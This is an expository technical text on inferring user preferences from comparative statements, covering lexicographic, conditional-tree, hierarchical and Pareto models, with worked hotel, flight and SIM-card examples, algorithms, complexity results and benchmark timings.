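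Even a user who states a preference for every attribute leaves most pairs undecided. Suppose a product has ten two-valued attributes and she states which value of each is better, all else equal, with no conditions. A chain of improvements can connect two products only if one of them has the better value on every attribute where they differ. This holds for 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or about 11%. With twenty attributes, the share falls to about 0.6%. A program can compute these preferences easily by comparing the attributes one by one. General CP-nets require much more computation because their conditions can make attributes change back and forth along a chain.

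Because this assumption is so weak, conclusions drawn from it are hard to dispute. If a user's statements are correct, the conclusions hold as long as her preferences form a weak order, whether she weighs attributes against each other, follows strict priorities or does neither.

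## Assuming one attribute decides first

A program can infer much more about the traveller if it assumes that she compares hotels on the attribute that matters most to her and considers the next attribute only when two hotels tie. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter, then by the next when the earlier ones match.

Under this assumption, a value that two hotels share makes no difference to how she ranks them. For example, her preference between a luxury hotel in the centre and a medium one outside it is the same whether both have pools or neither does.

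The program starts with no information about which attribute matters most to her or which value of each attribute she prefers. It infers what it can about both from her statements.

### Lexicographic models

A lexicographic model is a list of attributes, from most to least important, with a ranking of each attribute's values that allows no ties. The better of two alternatives is the one with the higher-ranked value on the first attribute in the list where they differ. If they match on every attribute in the list, they tie. The list can leave out attributes that the user ignores, and if it is empty, all alternatives tie.

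For example, one model for the hotels puts Location first, with city above not city, and Pool second, with pool above no pool. The three city hotels with a pool then tie for best, because the model does not include Quality.

These models do not allow trade-offs. If Location comes first, no improvement in quality makes up for a worse location. Whether people choose this way is an empirical question, separate from how to compute which preferences would follow if they did.

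The three hotel attributes allow only 211 lexicographic models, but 20 attributes with three values each allow about 9 × 10³³ models that use every attribute. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) describes the same obstacle in market research, where the number of rules without trade-offs that a consumer might follow grows as the factorial of the number of feature values. A program therefore needs a way to find a counter-model without checking every model.

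### Which attribute comes first

The three hotel statements are enough to show which attribute the user puts first. This table shows how each statement would restrict the ranking of an attribute's values if that attribute came first:

| First attribute | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | luxury above medium | no restriction | medium above luxury |
| Location | city above not city | no restriction | city above not city |
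| Pool | no pool above pool | pool above no pool | no restriction |

Quality cannot come first, because statements 1 and 3 would require opposite rankings of luxury and medium. Pool cannot come first either, because statements 1 and 2 would conflict. That leaves Location, with city above not city, so every hotel in the centre is at least as good as every hotel outside it. Wilson gives this as one of the new conclusions:

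> (medium, city, no pool) ≥ (luxury, not city, pool)

A recommender system could use this inference to show the first hotel before the second. The program can infer only that the first hotel is at least as good as the second, not that it is better, because the empty model also satisfies all three statements.

The program can now rank 42 of the 66 pairs of hotels, up from 12 when it assumed only a ranking. Location decides 36 of the 42, and statement 2 directly covers the other six. The program can't rank the remaining 24 pairs, which are hotels in the same location that differ in quality. With Location first, statements 1 and 3 hold whatever comes after it, so Quality could come second with its values in any order.

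A fourth statement can determine which attribute comes second. Suppose the user also states that (luxury, city, no pool) ≥ (medium, city, pool). Both hotels are in the city, so Location does not separate them. If Pool came second, no pool would have to rank above pool, which contradicts statement 2. So if any attribute comes second, it must be Quality, with luxury above medium.

The position of budget is still undetermined. Wilson determines it by assuming that the user's preferences about quality are *single-peaked* along the scale from budget to luxury, meaning that they decline on either side of her favourite value. Medium then cannot be the worst value, so budget must be. With four statements and this assumption, the program can rank all 66 pairs.

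These conclusions can be wrong about a user who makes trade-offs. Wilson describes one who gives a hotel 2 points for luxury, 3 for being in the centre and 4 for a pool, and ranks hotels by their totals. Her preferences fit statements 1 to 3. The totals are 5 against 4 for statement 1 and 7 against 6 for statement 3, and a pool always adds points, which satisfies statement 2. But she gives (medium, city, no pool) only 3 points and (luxury, not city, pool) 6, so the program's conclusion about these two hotels is false for her.

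A point-scoring model can also reproduce any lexicographic model on a finite set of alternatives, if the gaps between values of an important attribute are too large for less important attributes to outweigh. Any preference that holds for every point-scoring user who fits the statements is therefore also a lexicographic inference, though the reverse is not true.

Some of the conclusions also depend on the rule that values never tie. Suppose the user cares most about avoiding budget hotels and has no preference between medium and luxury. If she then looks at Location and Pool, in that order, her preferences can satisfy all three statements. She prefers (luxury, not city, pool) to (budget, city, pool), but the program concludes that the budget hotel is at least as good. Wilson suggests models with tied values as a variation.

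### A general language for statements

Wilson's algorithm accepts statements of the form

> p ≥ q ‖ T

Here p and q are descriptions that give values for some or all of the attributes, and T is a set of attributes that neither of them mentions. The statement means that any alternative fitting p is at least as good as any alternative fitting q, provided that the two match on every attribute in T. Attributes outside p, q and T can take any values. For the hotels, the language can express statements such as these:

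| Statement | Meaning | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| (luxury, city, no pool) ≥ (medium, not city, pool) ‖ ∅ | Statement 1 | 1 |
| pool ≥ no pool ‖ {Quality, Location} | Statement 2 | 6 |
| pool ≥ no pool ‖ {Quality} | A pool is at least as good as no pool at the same quality, wherever the hotels are | 12 |
| (luxury, pool) ≥ no pool ‖ {Location} | A luxury hotel with a pool is at least as good as any hotel without one in the same location | 6 |

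The last statement goes beyond the conditional preference theories of the previous section because its two sides describe different sets of attributes. Wilson had already shown in 2009 that inference from comparisons between such partial descriptions can be efficient if one assumes more than transitivity.

The language can express conditional preferences, but the conditions have no effect under the lexicographic assumption, because each model ranks the wines the same way whatever the soup. "With fish soup, white is at least as good as red" therefore has the same consequences as "white is at least as good as red, all else equal". The diner from the previous section strictly prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, so no lexicographic model fits her. Models whose priorities depend on earlier values can represent preferences like hers.

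To check statements against a model, a program looks at one attribute at a time. Let A be the set of attributes that come before attribute Y in the list, and write a(Y) for the value of Y in alternative a. The *projection* of the statements Γ onto Y, given A, is the set of value pairs

> {(a(Y), b(Y)) : Γ covers a ≥ b, and a and b match on every attribute in A}

If a and b differ on an attribute in A, that attribute has already decided between them, so Y does not matter. Otherwise Y may decide, so its ranking must not put b(Y) above a(Y). A model satisfies Γ exactly when the value ranking of each attribute in the list agrees with every pair in its projection.

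When A is empty, the projections for the hotels are the restrictions in the first table. When A contains Location, statements 1 and 3 drop out, and the only remaining pair with two different values is (pool, no pool), from statement 2.

The program can compute projections without listing all the alternatives. If p and q give different values to an attribute in A, the statement p ≥ q ‖ T contributes nothing. Otherwise it contributes every pair of values (y, y′) that meets these conditions:

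- If p gives a value for Y, then y is that value.
- If q gives a value for Y, then y′ is that value.
- If Y is in T, then y and y′ are equal.

If none of the conditions applies, the statement contributes every pair of values. No ranking without ties can satisfy them all, so Y cannot come next. A rule can make one attribute more important than another in this way. For instance, pool ≥ no pool ‖ {Quality} leaves Location free, so Location can come only after Pool. If this rule replaced statement 2, none of the three attributes could come first, and only the empty model would satisfy the statements.

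### Building a counter-model

To test whether Γ implies a ≥ b, the program tries to build a lexicographic model that satisfies Γ but ranks b above a. If a and b are the same alternative, the answer is yes at once. Otherwise, the program starts with an empty list and repeats the following steps:

1. Look for an unused attribute on which a and b differ and for which b's value can rank above a's. This is possible if the attribute's projection still has no cycle after the program adds the pair (b's value, a's value). If such an attribute exists, add it to the list and stop. The list is a counter-model, so a ≥ b does not follow.
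2. Otherwise, look for an unused attribute on which a and b match and whose projection has no cycle. If one exists, add it to the list, with any ranking of its values that agrees with the projection, and go back to step 1.
3. If neither kind of attribute exists, stop. There is no counter-model, so a ≥ b follows.

Here, a cycle must pass through at least two different values. An attribute added in step 2 does not decide between a and b, but it may settle some of the statements and so allow a later attribute to decide between them.

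The query (medium, city, no pool) ≥ (luxury, not city, pool) compares two hotels that differ on all three attributes, so step 1 checks each attribute. The projections of Quality and Pool already contain cycles. For Location, the counter-model would have to rank "not city" above "city", which forms a cycle with the pair (city, not city) from statements 1 and 3. Step 2 finds nothing either, because the hotels do not match on any attribute. The program therefore stops in the first round and infers the preference.

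The query (luxury, city, no pool) ≥ (medium, city, pool) takes two rounds. In the first round, Quality and Pool again have cycles, but the query's two hotels match on Location, so step 2 adds Location with city above not city. Statements 1 and 3 then no longer restrict Quality, so in the second round step 1 adds Quality with medium above luxury. The resulting counter-model has Location first and Quality second, so the preference does not follow from the three statements.

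### Why the program never backtracks

The algorithm can order the attributes without the backtracking such a search would normally need, because an early choice never blocks a later one. Adding attributes to A can only remove pairs from a projection, since any alternatives that match on the larger set also match on the smaller one. So an attribute that can come next with a certain ranking of its values can also come later with the same ranking. The rankings chosen for earlier attributes have no effect, because the projection depends only on which attributes are in A.

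Wilson uses this property to prove the algorithm correct. If the algorithm answers "no", it has built a counter-model. Suppose instead that it answers "yes" even though a counter-model exists. We can cut the counter-model off after the attribute that ranks b above a, so that a and b match on all its attributes except the last. The algorithm's list contains only attributes on which a and b match, so it lacks at least one attribute of the counter-model.

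The algorithm's list contains every attribute that comes before the first missing one in the counter-model, so the missing attribute could also come next in the algorithm's list. If a and b match on it, step 2 would have added it. If they differ on it, it is the last attribute of the counter-model, and step 1 would have used it to rank b above a. Either way, the algorithm would not have stopped, so there can be no counter-model.

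The running time grows at most in proportion to n²|Γ|d, where n is the number of attributes, |Γ| is the number of statements, and d is the average number of values per attribute. There are at most n rounds, each round examines at most n attributes, and each examination goes through the statements and the attribute's values. For 20 attributes with three values each and 50 statements, the product is 60,000, even though there are about 9 × 10³³ models that use every attribute. Inference from rules that is PSPACE-complete when the program assumes only a ranking therefore takes polynomial time under the lexicographic assumption.

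The proof requires only that an attribute allowed early stays allowed later, so the algorithm also works with other kinds of information that have this property. A user can state that Location matters more than Pool, that the most important attribute is one of three she names, or that her preferences about quality are single-peaked. She can also combine such restrictions with "and" or "or". She cannot require that Pool be among her two most important attributes if she uses it at all, because that would allow Pool early but not later.

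### Strict preferences and negated rules

Strict preferences need a different method. A model in which two hotels tie satisfies a non-strict preference between them but not a strict one, and adding another attribute to the model's list may break the tie in the right direction. A program that builds the list one attribute at a time therefore has to accept models that do not yet satisfy every statement.

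Kohli and Jedidi's 2007 work covered only strict comparisons of complete alternatives, and Wilson's 2014 algorithm covered only non-strict statements. In 2017 Wilson and George extended lexicographic inference to languages that include strict statements and some negations. Their longer 2024 version contains the proofs.

A strict rule can be read in two ways. A *fully strict* rule makes the preferred alternative better in every pair it covers. A *weakly strict* rule makes it at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. Suppose a user says that a luxury hotel with a pool is better than any hotel without one in the same location. A model that uses only Quality, with luxury at the top, satisfies the weakly strict reading because the luxury hotel with a pool beats medium and budget hotels. It fails the fully strict reading because two luxury hotels tie even if only one has a pool.

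The method relies on joining two models. "P followed by Q" is the list P with the attributes of Q that P does not already use added at the end. In an example with flights, P has Airline first (KLM above LAN) and Time second (day above night), while Q has Class first (economy above business) and Time second (night above day). P followed by Q is then Airline, Time and Class, with day above night because P already ranks times.

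A model *extends* another if its list begins with the other's whole list. Call a model *compatible* with a statement if the model, or some extension of it, satisfies the statement. Wilson and George then define the central property:

> A statement is strongly compositional if, whenever P is compatible with it and Q satisfies it, P followed by Q also satisfies it.

The strict comparison a > b has this property. If P is compatible with it, P cannot rank b above a, because no extension of P would reverse that ranking. If P ranks a above b, P followed by Q does too. If a and b tie in P, they match on all of P's attributes, so the attribute that decides between them in Q is not in P, and P followed by Q ranks them as Q does.

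All non-strict, weakly strict and fully strict statements in the language are strongly compositional. So are negations of non-strict statements whose two sides describe the same attributes. For example, a lexicographic model violates statement 2 exactly when its list includes Pool and ranks "no pool" above "pool". It violates the broader rule pool ≥ no pool ‖ {Quality} in that case, and also when Location comes before Pool or appears without it. The program needs such negations to answer queries about whole rules.

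To check consistency, a *greedy* algorithm adds attributes without ever revising a choice:

1. Start with the empty model. If some statement is impossible by itself, such as a > a, the statements are inconsistent.
2. Add any unused attribute, with a ranking of its values, that keeps the model compatible with each statement taken separately. Repeat until no such attribute is left.
3. Check whether the final model satisfies all the statements. They are consistent if it does and inconsistent if it does not.

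If any model satisfies all the statements, the greedy algorithm finds one. Suppose Q is such a model, and let P be the algorithm's final model. P is compatible with each statement, so by strong compositionality P followed by Q satisfies them all. If Q contained any attributes that P lacks, the algorithm could have added the first of them to P, but it stopped because no more could be added. So P followed by Q is just P, and P satisfies all the statements.

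The flights show why the final check is necessary. A user makes two statements:

- (KLM, day, economy) > (KLM, night, business)
- (KLM, night, business) ≥ (LAN, day, economy)

To test whether she also prefers (LAN, day, economy) to (LAN, night, business), the program adds the opposite statement, (LAN, night, business) ≥ (LAN, day, economy), and checks all three for consistency. Time cannot come first, because her first statement would require day above night and her second would require night above day. Class cannot come first for the same kind of reason. The program therefore puts Airline first, with KLM above LAN.

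This settles her second statement, but the first still requires day above night or economy above business, and the added statement requires the opposite in each case. No attribute fits, so the program stops with Airline alone. An extension could satisfy either of these statements, but not both. In the final check, the two KLM flights tie, which contradicts her first statement. The three statements are therefore inconsistent, so her preference between the LAN flights follows. It follows from her first statement alone, because the KLM pair and the LAN pair differ only in airline.

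For general rules, the program must check several conditions before it adds an attribute to the list. A rule is unsettled if no attribute already in the list has different values on the rule's two sides. An attribute cannot come next if an unsettled rule leaves it free. If an unsettled rule mentions the attribute only on the preferred side, the value there must be the best one. If the rule mentions it only on the other side, the value must be the worst one. In the rule about luxury hotels with pools, Quality can come before Pool only if luxury is the best quality. These requirements must also be consistent with one another and with the value pairs from the other rules. A negated rule contributes its pair in reverse as long as the list contains only attributes that have to match in the alternatives the rule compares.

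Consistency checking for this language takes O(n²|Γ|) time. The factor d disappears because each statement contributes at most one pair of values for each attribute. Wilson and George used the method to find optimal alternatives in random problems with up to 1,000 attributes and 1,000 statements.

Strong compositionality also holds for restrictions on how a user can rank the values of an attribute, including the assumption that her preferences are single-peaked. George's doctoral thesis, *Preference inference based on lexicographic and Pareto models* (2019), extends the greedy algorithm to other classes of models. The algorithm is fast only if each of its steps is fast. George finds that comparisons are strongly compositional for several kinds of hierarchical models, in which criteria can be equally important, but that checking consistency for such models is NP-complete.

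### When a single attribute decides everything

A program that has very few of a user's stated preferences can make the even stronger assumption that the user compares alternatives on one attribute and ignores the others. A *single-attribute model* consists of that attribute and a ranking of its values without ties. The program does not know which attribute the user compares.

Inference then splits into a separate test for each attribute. Γ implies a ≥ b exactly when every attribute meets at least one of these conditions:

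- The statements' value pairs for the attribute contain a cycle, so it cannot be the one that decides.
- a and b have the same value.
- A chain of the statements' value pairs leads from a's value to b's value.

This applies the chain result from the previous section to values instead of alternatives, so an attribute that meets none of the conditions provides a counter-model. The test takes O(n|Γ|d) time, a factor of n less than Wilson's lexicographic algorithm.

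When a and b differ on every attribute, the two assumptions give the same answer, because the first attribute of a lexicographic model then decides the comparison. A program can therefore use the simpler test for a pair such as (medium, city, no pool) and (luxury, not city, pool).

When alternatives share a value, the single-attribute assumption can add inferences. Suppose the program has only statement 1, (luxury, city, no pool) ≥ (medium, not city, pool). If Quality decides, luxury ranks above medium. If Pool decides, no pool ranks above pool. If Location decides, any two hotels in the centre tie. In all three cases,

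> (luxury, city, no pool) ≥ (medium, city, pool)

Lexicographic inference does not support this conclusion. The user might have made statement 1 only because of Location, and her second attribute might be Pool, with pool above no pool. She would then prefer the medium hotel when both are in the centre. From statement 1 alone, lexicographic inference derives no preference beyond the statement itself, while the single-attribute assumption implies a preference in 23 more pairs of hotels.

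Wilson also gives a set of proof rules that derive exactly the preferences that follow under the single-attribute assumption. In the last two rules, X is an attribute and c and d are alternatives, like a and b:

- **Reflexivity:** a ≥ a.
- **Transitivity:** From a ≥ b and b ≥ c, derive a ≥ c.
- **Crossing:** From a ≥ b and c ≥ d, derive a′ ≥ b′, where a′ is a with its value of X replaced by c's, and b′ is b with its value of X replaced by d's.
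- **Irrelevant Variable:** If c ≥ d and d ≥ c, and c and d differ on X, then a ≥ b remains true whatever values of X we give to a and b.

Crossing is valid because only one attribute decides. If that attribute is X, then a′ and b′ compare as c and d do. If it is any other attribute, they compare as a and b do. The Irrelevant Variable rule is valid because different values never tie, so X cannot be the deciding attribute when c and d tie.

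The conclusion about the two hotels in the centre follows from statement 1 by one use of Crossing. Let a ≥ b be statement 1, let c and d both be (medium, city, pool), and let X be Location. Then c ≥ d holds by Reflexivity, and replacing both locations in statement 1 with city gives (luxury, city, no pool) ≥ (medium, city, pool).

Crossing can also give both hotels a pool, which yields (luxury, city, pool) ≥ (medium, city, pool). If the program also has statement 3, Crossing turns it into (medium, city, pool) ≥ (luxury, city, pool). The preference then holds in both directions between hotels that differ only in quality, so by the Irrelevant Variable rule, Quality does not matter to the user at all.

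Given all three hotel statements, the assumption leads to extreme conclusions. Location is the only attribute that can decide first, so the program gives a result for all 66 pairs, but it infers a tie for 30 of them. For example, it concludes that the user is indifferent between a budget hotel without a pool and a luxury hotel with one if both are in the centre, even though nothing she said suggests this.

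Although the single-attribute assumption is stronger, it can accommodate any non-strict statements that fit a lexicographic model with at least one attribute, because that model's first attribute satisfies them by itself. This is not true of strict statements such as the user's two about flights, which fit a lexicographic model but no single-attribute model. The first statement requires either Time or Class to decide, and the second fails in both cases.

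Allowing tied values makes the assumption less extreme. If the statements require luxury above medium and also medium above luxury, they then mean only that the two tie, so Quality could still be the deciding attribute. The Irrelevant Variable rule no longer applies, and the other three rules are enough to derive every preference that follows from the stated ones. From the three hotel statements, the program can still infer (medium, city, no pool) ≥ (luxury, not city, pool), but it can no longer infer that a budget hotel in the centre is as good as a luxury one there.

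## Conditional priorities, equal importance and Pareto models

A lexicographic model applies the same order of attributes and the same ranking of each attribute's values to every pair of alternatives. Many people's preferences don't fit this model. A traveller may care how long a trip to Paris lasts but not how long a trip to London lasts, and someone choosing a phone contract may add two prices together instead of treating one as more important. Models that allow such preferences fit more users, but inference is still fast in only some of these models.

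### Priorities that depend on earlier values

In *Efficient Inference for Expressive Comparative Preference Languages* (2009), Wilson arranges attributes in a tree. The top node holds the most important attribute and a ranking of its values. Each value can lead to another node, whose attribute and ranking apply only to alternatives with that value. To compare two alternatives, one starts at the top and follows the branch for the values they share. The ranking at the first node where they differ determines which is preferred. If they reach the end of a branch without differing, they tie.

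In Wilson's example, a trip has a destination (Paris or London), a season (spring or summer) and a length (one week or two). One possible tree has Destination at the top, with Paris preferred to London. The Paris branch leads to Length, with one week preferred to two. The London branch has no further variables, so all trips to London tie.

A node can rank several values equally, but a value that ties with another cannot lead to a further node. Suppose Paris and London tied, and Length mattered only for Paris. A one-week and a two-week trip to Paris would then both tie with every trip to London, but the one-week trip would be better than the two-week trip, so the preferences would not form a weak order.

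A tree can represent the preferences of the diner who wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, which no lexicographic model fits. Her tree has the main course at the top, then soup, then wine, with a separate ranking of the wines below each soup. If each node holds one attribute, her five statements require the main course to be at the top. If soup were there instead, her statements about meat and fish would force the two soups to tie, and the same would happen to the two wines if wine were at the top. Wilson does not allow a node whose values all tie, since it would decide nothing. The main course therefore decides first, and every dinner with meat is at least as good as every dinner with fish. In particular, (meat, vegetable soup, white) is at least as good as (fish, vegetable soup, red), the one pair that chains left undecided.

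### Following a single branch

Only the branch of the tree that a and b share affects how they compare, so a program can test whether a ≥ b follows by trying to build a counter-model that consists of that branch alone. It builds the branch from the top with almost the same steps as the lexicographic algorithm. It looks for a node that can rank b above a, and if there is none, it adds a node on which a and b match and tries again.

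In a lexicographic model, a comparison restricts the next attribute if its two alternatives match on all the earlier ones. In a tree, a comparison restricts the next node only if both alternatives also have the values that lead to that node. A comparison between two trips to London therefore doesn't affect how the tree ranks trip lengths in its Paris branch.

Wilson's traveller makes three statements:

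1. (Paris, spring) ≥ London, if the trips have the same length
2. (summer, one week) ≥ (spring, two weeks), if they have the same destination
3. (London, two weeks) ≥ (London, one week), whatever the seasons

Suppose the program is testing whether two weeks in Paris in spring are at least as good as one. It can put Destination at the top, with Paris above London. Statements 1 and 3 don't apply on the Paris branch because they involve trips to London. Only statement 2 applies, and it ranks one week at least as high as two. The program can therefore add Length, with one week above two. This gives a counter-model, so the preference does not follow.

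The statements do imply that every trip to Paris is at least as good as every trip to London, which decides 16 of the 28 pairs of trips. This follows because Destination must come first. Neither Season nor Length can be at the top, because the statements would force its values to tie. Statements 2 and 3 require opposite rankings of the two lengths, and statement 3 covers trips in any two seasons, so it requires each season to rank at least as high as the other. Some of the implied preferences do not follow from chains. For example, no statement ranks two weeks in Paris in summer above any other trip, so no chain can start from it.

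Below London, however, statements 2 and 3 again force ties on both Season and Length. The program would infer that the traveller is indifferent among all four trips to London, although she said she prefers two weeks there to one. To avoid such inferences, Wilson lets a node hold a small set of attributes and rank combinations of their values. A node for Season and Length together can rank two weeks in summer first and one week in spring last. One week in summer and two weeks in spring tie in between, because statement 2 ranks the summer trip at least as high and statement 3 ranks the spring trip at least as high.

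Inference becomes more cautious as k, the largest number of attributes that a node can hold, increases. If a node can hold all the attributes, a tree with a single node can represent any weak order that ranks at least one alternative above another, so the only preferences that can be inferred are those that follow from chaining stated preferences together. A larger k also makes the algorithm slower, since it takes O(mnᵏ⁺¹) time for m statements and n attributes with a limited number of values each. With 20 attributes and 50 statements, mnᵏ⁺¹ is 20,000 for k = 1, 400,000 for k = 2 and 8 million for k = 3.

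The program never has to backtrack because, as in the lexicographic case, a node that is possible now stays possible later. If the branch has already used some of the attributes in a larger node, the remaining ones can still form a node of their own.

The algorithm accepts all statements that CP-nets and conditional preference theories allow, with or without cycles, as well as comparisons between descriptions that mention different attributes. Wilson also considers statements whose two sides are logical formulas, such as "Paris, or one week in summer". Working out which values such a statement compares is NP-complete in general, but a user's formula will probably mention only a few attributes, which keeps the problem small.

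### Phone contracts and ordered criteria

Conditional trees treat each attribute's best value as unknown. When the program has criteria instead, it can also consider users who add up scores. The hierarchical models of Wilson and colleagues from the first section describe such users by comparing total scores level by level.

Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2017), in *Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical and Simple Lexicographic Models*, illustrate this with a user choosing a prepaid SIM card. Four providers, here called Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta, charge these prices in cents:

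| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB of data | 18 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Text message | 15 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| Minute of calls | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

A user who needs no data and cares equally about texts and calls has a model with one level. The totals are 25 for Alpha, 28 for Beta, 29 for Gamma and 28 for Delta, so she likes Alpha best, Beta and Delta equally, and Gamma least.

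Inference is fast if the program assumes that no two criteria share a level. Suppose the user states that Alpha ≥ Beta and Beta > Gamma. To test whether Beta > Delta follows, the program adds the opposite, Delta ≥ Beta, and checks all three statements for consistency. A criterion *supports* a statement if the preferred alternative does better on it, and *opposes* the statement if the preferred alternative does worse.

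| Criterion | Alpha ≥ Beta | Beta > Gamma | Delta ≥ Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | opposes | opposes | supports |
| Texts | supports | opposes | supports |
| Calls | supports | supports | opposes |

The program then builds a list of criteria in order of importance:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Add any unused criterion, provided that every statement it opposes already has support from a criterion in the list. Repeat until no criterion qualifies.
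3. The statements are consistent exactly when each strict statement has support from some criterion in the list.

With all three statements, the program cannot add anything to the empty list, because each criterion opposes at least one of them. The strict statement Beta > Gamma therefore has no support, so the three statements are inconsistent, and Beta > Delta follows. With only the user's own two statements, the program can start with calls, which support both. It can then add texts and data in either order, and the resulting list satisfies both statements.

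The program can add criteria in any order without changing the answer. A supported statement stays supported as the list grows, so a criterion that can be added next can also be added later, as in the lexicographic algorithm.

For each unused criterion, the program can keep a count of the unsupported statements that the criterion opposes. Each statement gains support only once, and when it does, the program updates at most one count per criterion. The test therefore takes O(|Γ||C|) time, where C is the set of criteria.

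If the statements are consistent, the test also shows which criteria the user must be ignoring. Suppose she says that Alpha is at least as good as a provider with the same prices for data and calls but cheaper texts. Alpha is worse on the price of texts and better on no other criterion, so the price of texts cannot appear in any model that fits her statements. The program can delete such criteria without changing any inference.

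A program might instead assume that the user considers every criterion. If her statements fit at least one such model, the assumption adds no non-strict inferences. But whenever a ≥ b follows and a and b have different scores on some criterion, a > b now follows too.

When criteria have a strict order, only the direction of a difference matters, not its size. One of the proof rules in the 2017 paper therefore allows a new statement to be derived from any statement by multiplying both alternatives' scores on each criterion by a positive number, which can differ between criteria. The rule fails when criteria share a level, because the program then adds their scores. For example, if distance and price share a level, measuring distance in metres instead of kilometres can change which alternative is preferred.

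### When criteria can share a level

If texts and calls can share a level, Beta > Delta no longer follows. A model with texts and calls at the top and data below satisfies both of the user's statements, since the totals for Alpha, Beta and Gamma are 25, 28 and 29. Beta and Delta tie at 28, so the model prefers Delta for its cheaper data.

The three alternatives from the first section, with costs a = (0, 2, 1), b = (2, 0, 0) and c = (1, 2, 0), are few enough to check every possible top level by hand:

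| Criteria at the top | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Can the model satisfy a ≥ b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | yes, if criterion 3 is unused |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | no |

The table shows why a ≥ b implies a ≥ c. The models that fit a ≥ b are the empty one and those in the rows marked "yes". In these models, c never has a lower total than a at the top. The two have equal totals only when criteria 1 and 3 are at the top, and criterion 2, the only one left, does not separate them either.

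If the user states a > b, criterion 1 must be at the top, either alone or together with criterion 3. In the second case a and c tie, so a > c does not follow. A program that assumes a strict order of importance excludes that case and can infer a > c.

### Why shared levels make inference hard

Three criteria allow only seven top levels, but the number roughly doubles with each added criterion. Wilson and colleagues prove that inference is coNP-complete once a level can hold two criteria, even if every statement is non-strict. They show that a program for this kind of inference could also solve 3-SAT.

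Their 2017 paper works through an instance with three variables, p₁, p₂ and p₃, and two conditions:

- p₁ is true, or p₂ is true, or p₃ is false.
- p₁ is false, or p₂ is true, or p₃ is true.

For each variable pᵢ, the translation uses a criterion tᵢ for "true", a criterion fᵢ for "false" and a helper criterion hᵢ. It also uses one further criterion, z. Every alternative scores either 0 or 1 on each criterion, and lower is better. The query is whether a ≥ b follows, where a scores 1 on z and 0 on everything else, and b scores 0 on everything. A counter-model must rank b strictly above a, so it has to include z.

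Three groups of statements then make every counter-model correspond to a solution:

1. **No variable is both true and false.** For each variable, the user is indifferent between an alternative that costs 1 on tᵢ and fᵢ and an alternative that costs 1 on hᵢ. (This takes two non-strict statements, one in each direction.) The two tie only if their totals are equal at every level. A level that contains tᵢ must therefore contain hᵢ as well, and the same goes for a level that contains fᵢ. Since hᵢ can appear only once and a level holds at most two criteria, a model cannot include both tᵢ and fᵢ.
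2. **Every variable is true or false.** For each variable, an alternative that costs 1 only on z is at least as good as one that costs 1 on tᵢ and fᵢ. A model that includes z violates this statement unless it also includes tᵢ or fᵢ.
3. **Every condition holds.** For each condition, an alternative that costs 1 only on z is at least as good as one that costs 1 on the criteria that would make the condition hold. For the condition that p₁ is true, p₂ is true or p₃ is false, these are t₁, t₂ and f₃. A model that includes z must include at least one of them.

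A counter-model therefore includes exactly one of tᵢ and fᵢ for each variable, and the resulting assignment satisfies both conditions. Conversely, every solution gives a counter-model. For example, if p₁ and p₂ are true and p₃ is false, the levels of the counter-model from top to bottom are {t₁, h₁}, {t₂, h₂}, {f₃, h₃} and {z}. The preference a ≥ b therefore follows exactly when the 3-SAT instance has no solution.

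The translation is small, needing only 10 criteria and 11 statements for this instance. If a level can hold more criteria, up to t, each variable gets t − 1 helpers instead of one, and the argument still works.

The helpers show why a greedy test fails for these models. The levels {t₁, h₁} and {f₁, h₁} are both possible at the start, but adding one rules out the other. A program that adds the wrong one may have to backtrack.

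Nodes with several attributes do not cause this problem in Wilson's trees. Such a node can rank combinations of values in any way the statements allow, so if the branch has already used one of the node's attributes, the rest can still form a node. But a hierarchical level has to rank alternatives by their total, and moving one criterion higher up may leave a total that contradicts a statement the original total satisfied. Wilson and colleagues point out that adding such levels to the trees would make inference from them hard too, unless P = NP.

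The difficulty comes from not knowing which criteria belong in the same group. Suppose we know that texts and calls are equally important and that data forms its own group, but not which group comes first. The program can then replace texts and calls with a single criterion whose score is their sum and run the greedy test. Inference with any fixed grouping therefore takes polynomial time.

### Searching for a model with shared levels

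When the grouping is unknown, a program can still use the greedy test to shorten the search. *Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models* proves that the program never has to reconsider levels with a single criterion if the method of combining scores is *strictly monotonic*, meaning that raising one score always raises the combined score, as with addition but not taking the maximum.

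The program therefore starts by adding as many single criteria as the greedy test allows. If some strict statement still lacks support, it tries a shared level, which contains two or more criteria, then adds single criteria again, and repeats these two steps as needed. It backtracks only over the shared levels. A second version also records shared levels that failed. If the search fails after adding a level B to a given list, no model that starts with that list can have all the criteria in B together in a later level, so the program can skip such levels.

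*Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models* compares both versions with a general-purpose solver for integer programming, which received the same problem as a set of linear constraints. The test instances were random, with scores from 0 to 5 and about half of the statements strict. These are the mean times in seconds:

| Criteria | Statements | Search | Search with memory of failures | Integer programming |
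|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10.53 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 149.81 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 220.28 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.29 | 0.28 | over 41,472 |

For 20 criteria and 15 statements, the solver took more than 11 hours on average, while each search took less than a third of a second. Remembering failures made little difference to the search time. The constraint formulation was fairly simple, so a better one might narrow the gap, and real users' statements may be easier or harder than random ones. But 15 statements from a shopper about products with 20 criteria are well within the range where the search is fast, even though the problem is NP-complete.

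### Pareto models

Hierarchical models put some criteria ahead of others, unless all the criteria share one level. A *Pareto model* has no order of importance. One alternative is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in every respect that the user cares about. Economists use this comparison to define Pareto efficiency, and database researchers use it to filter search results. In *Preference Inference Based on Pareto Models*, George and Wilson (2016) study what follows from a user's statements if she compares alternatives this way.

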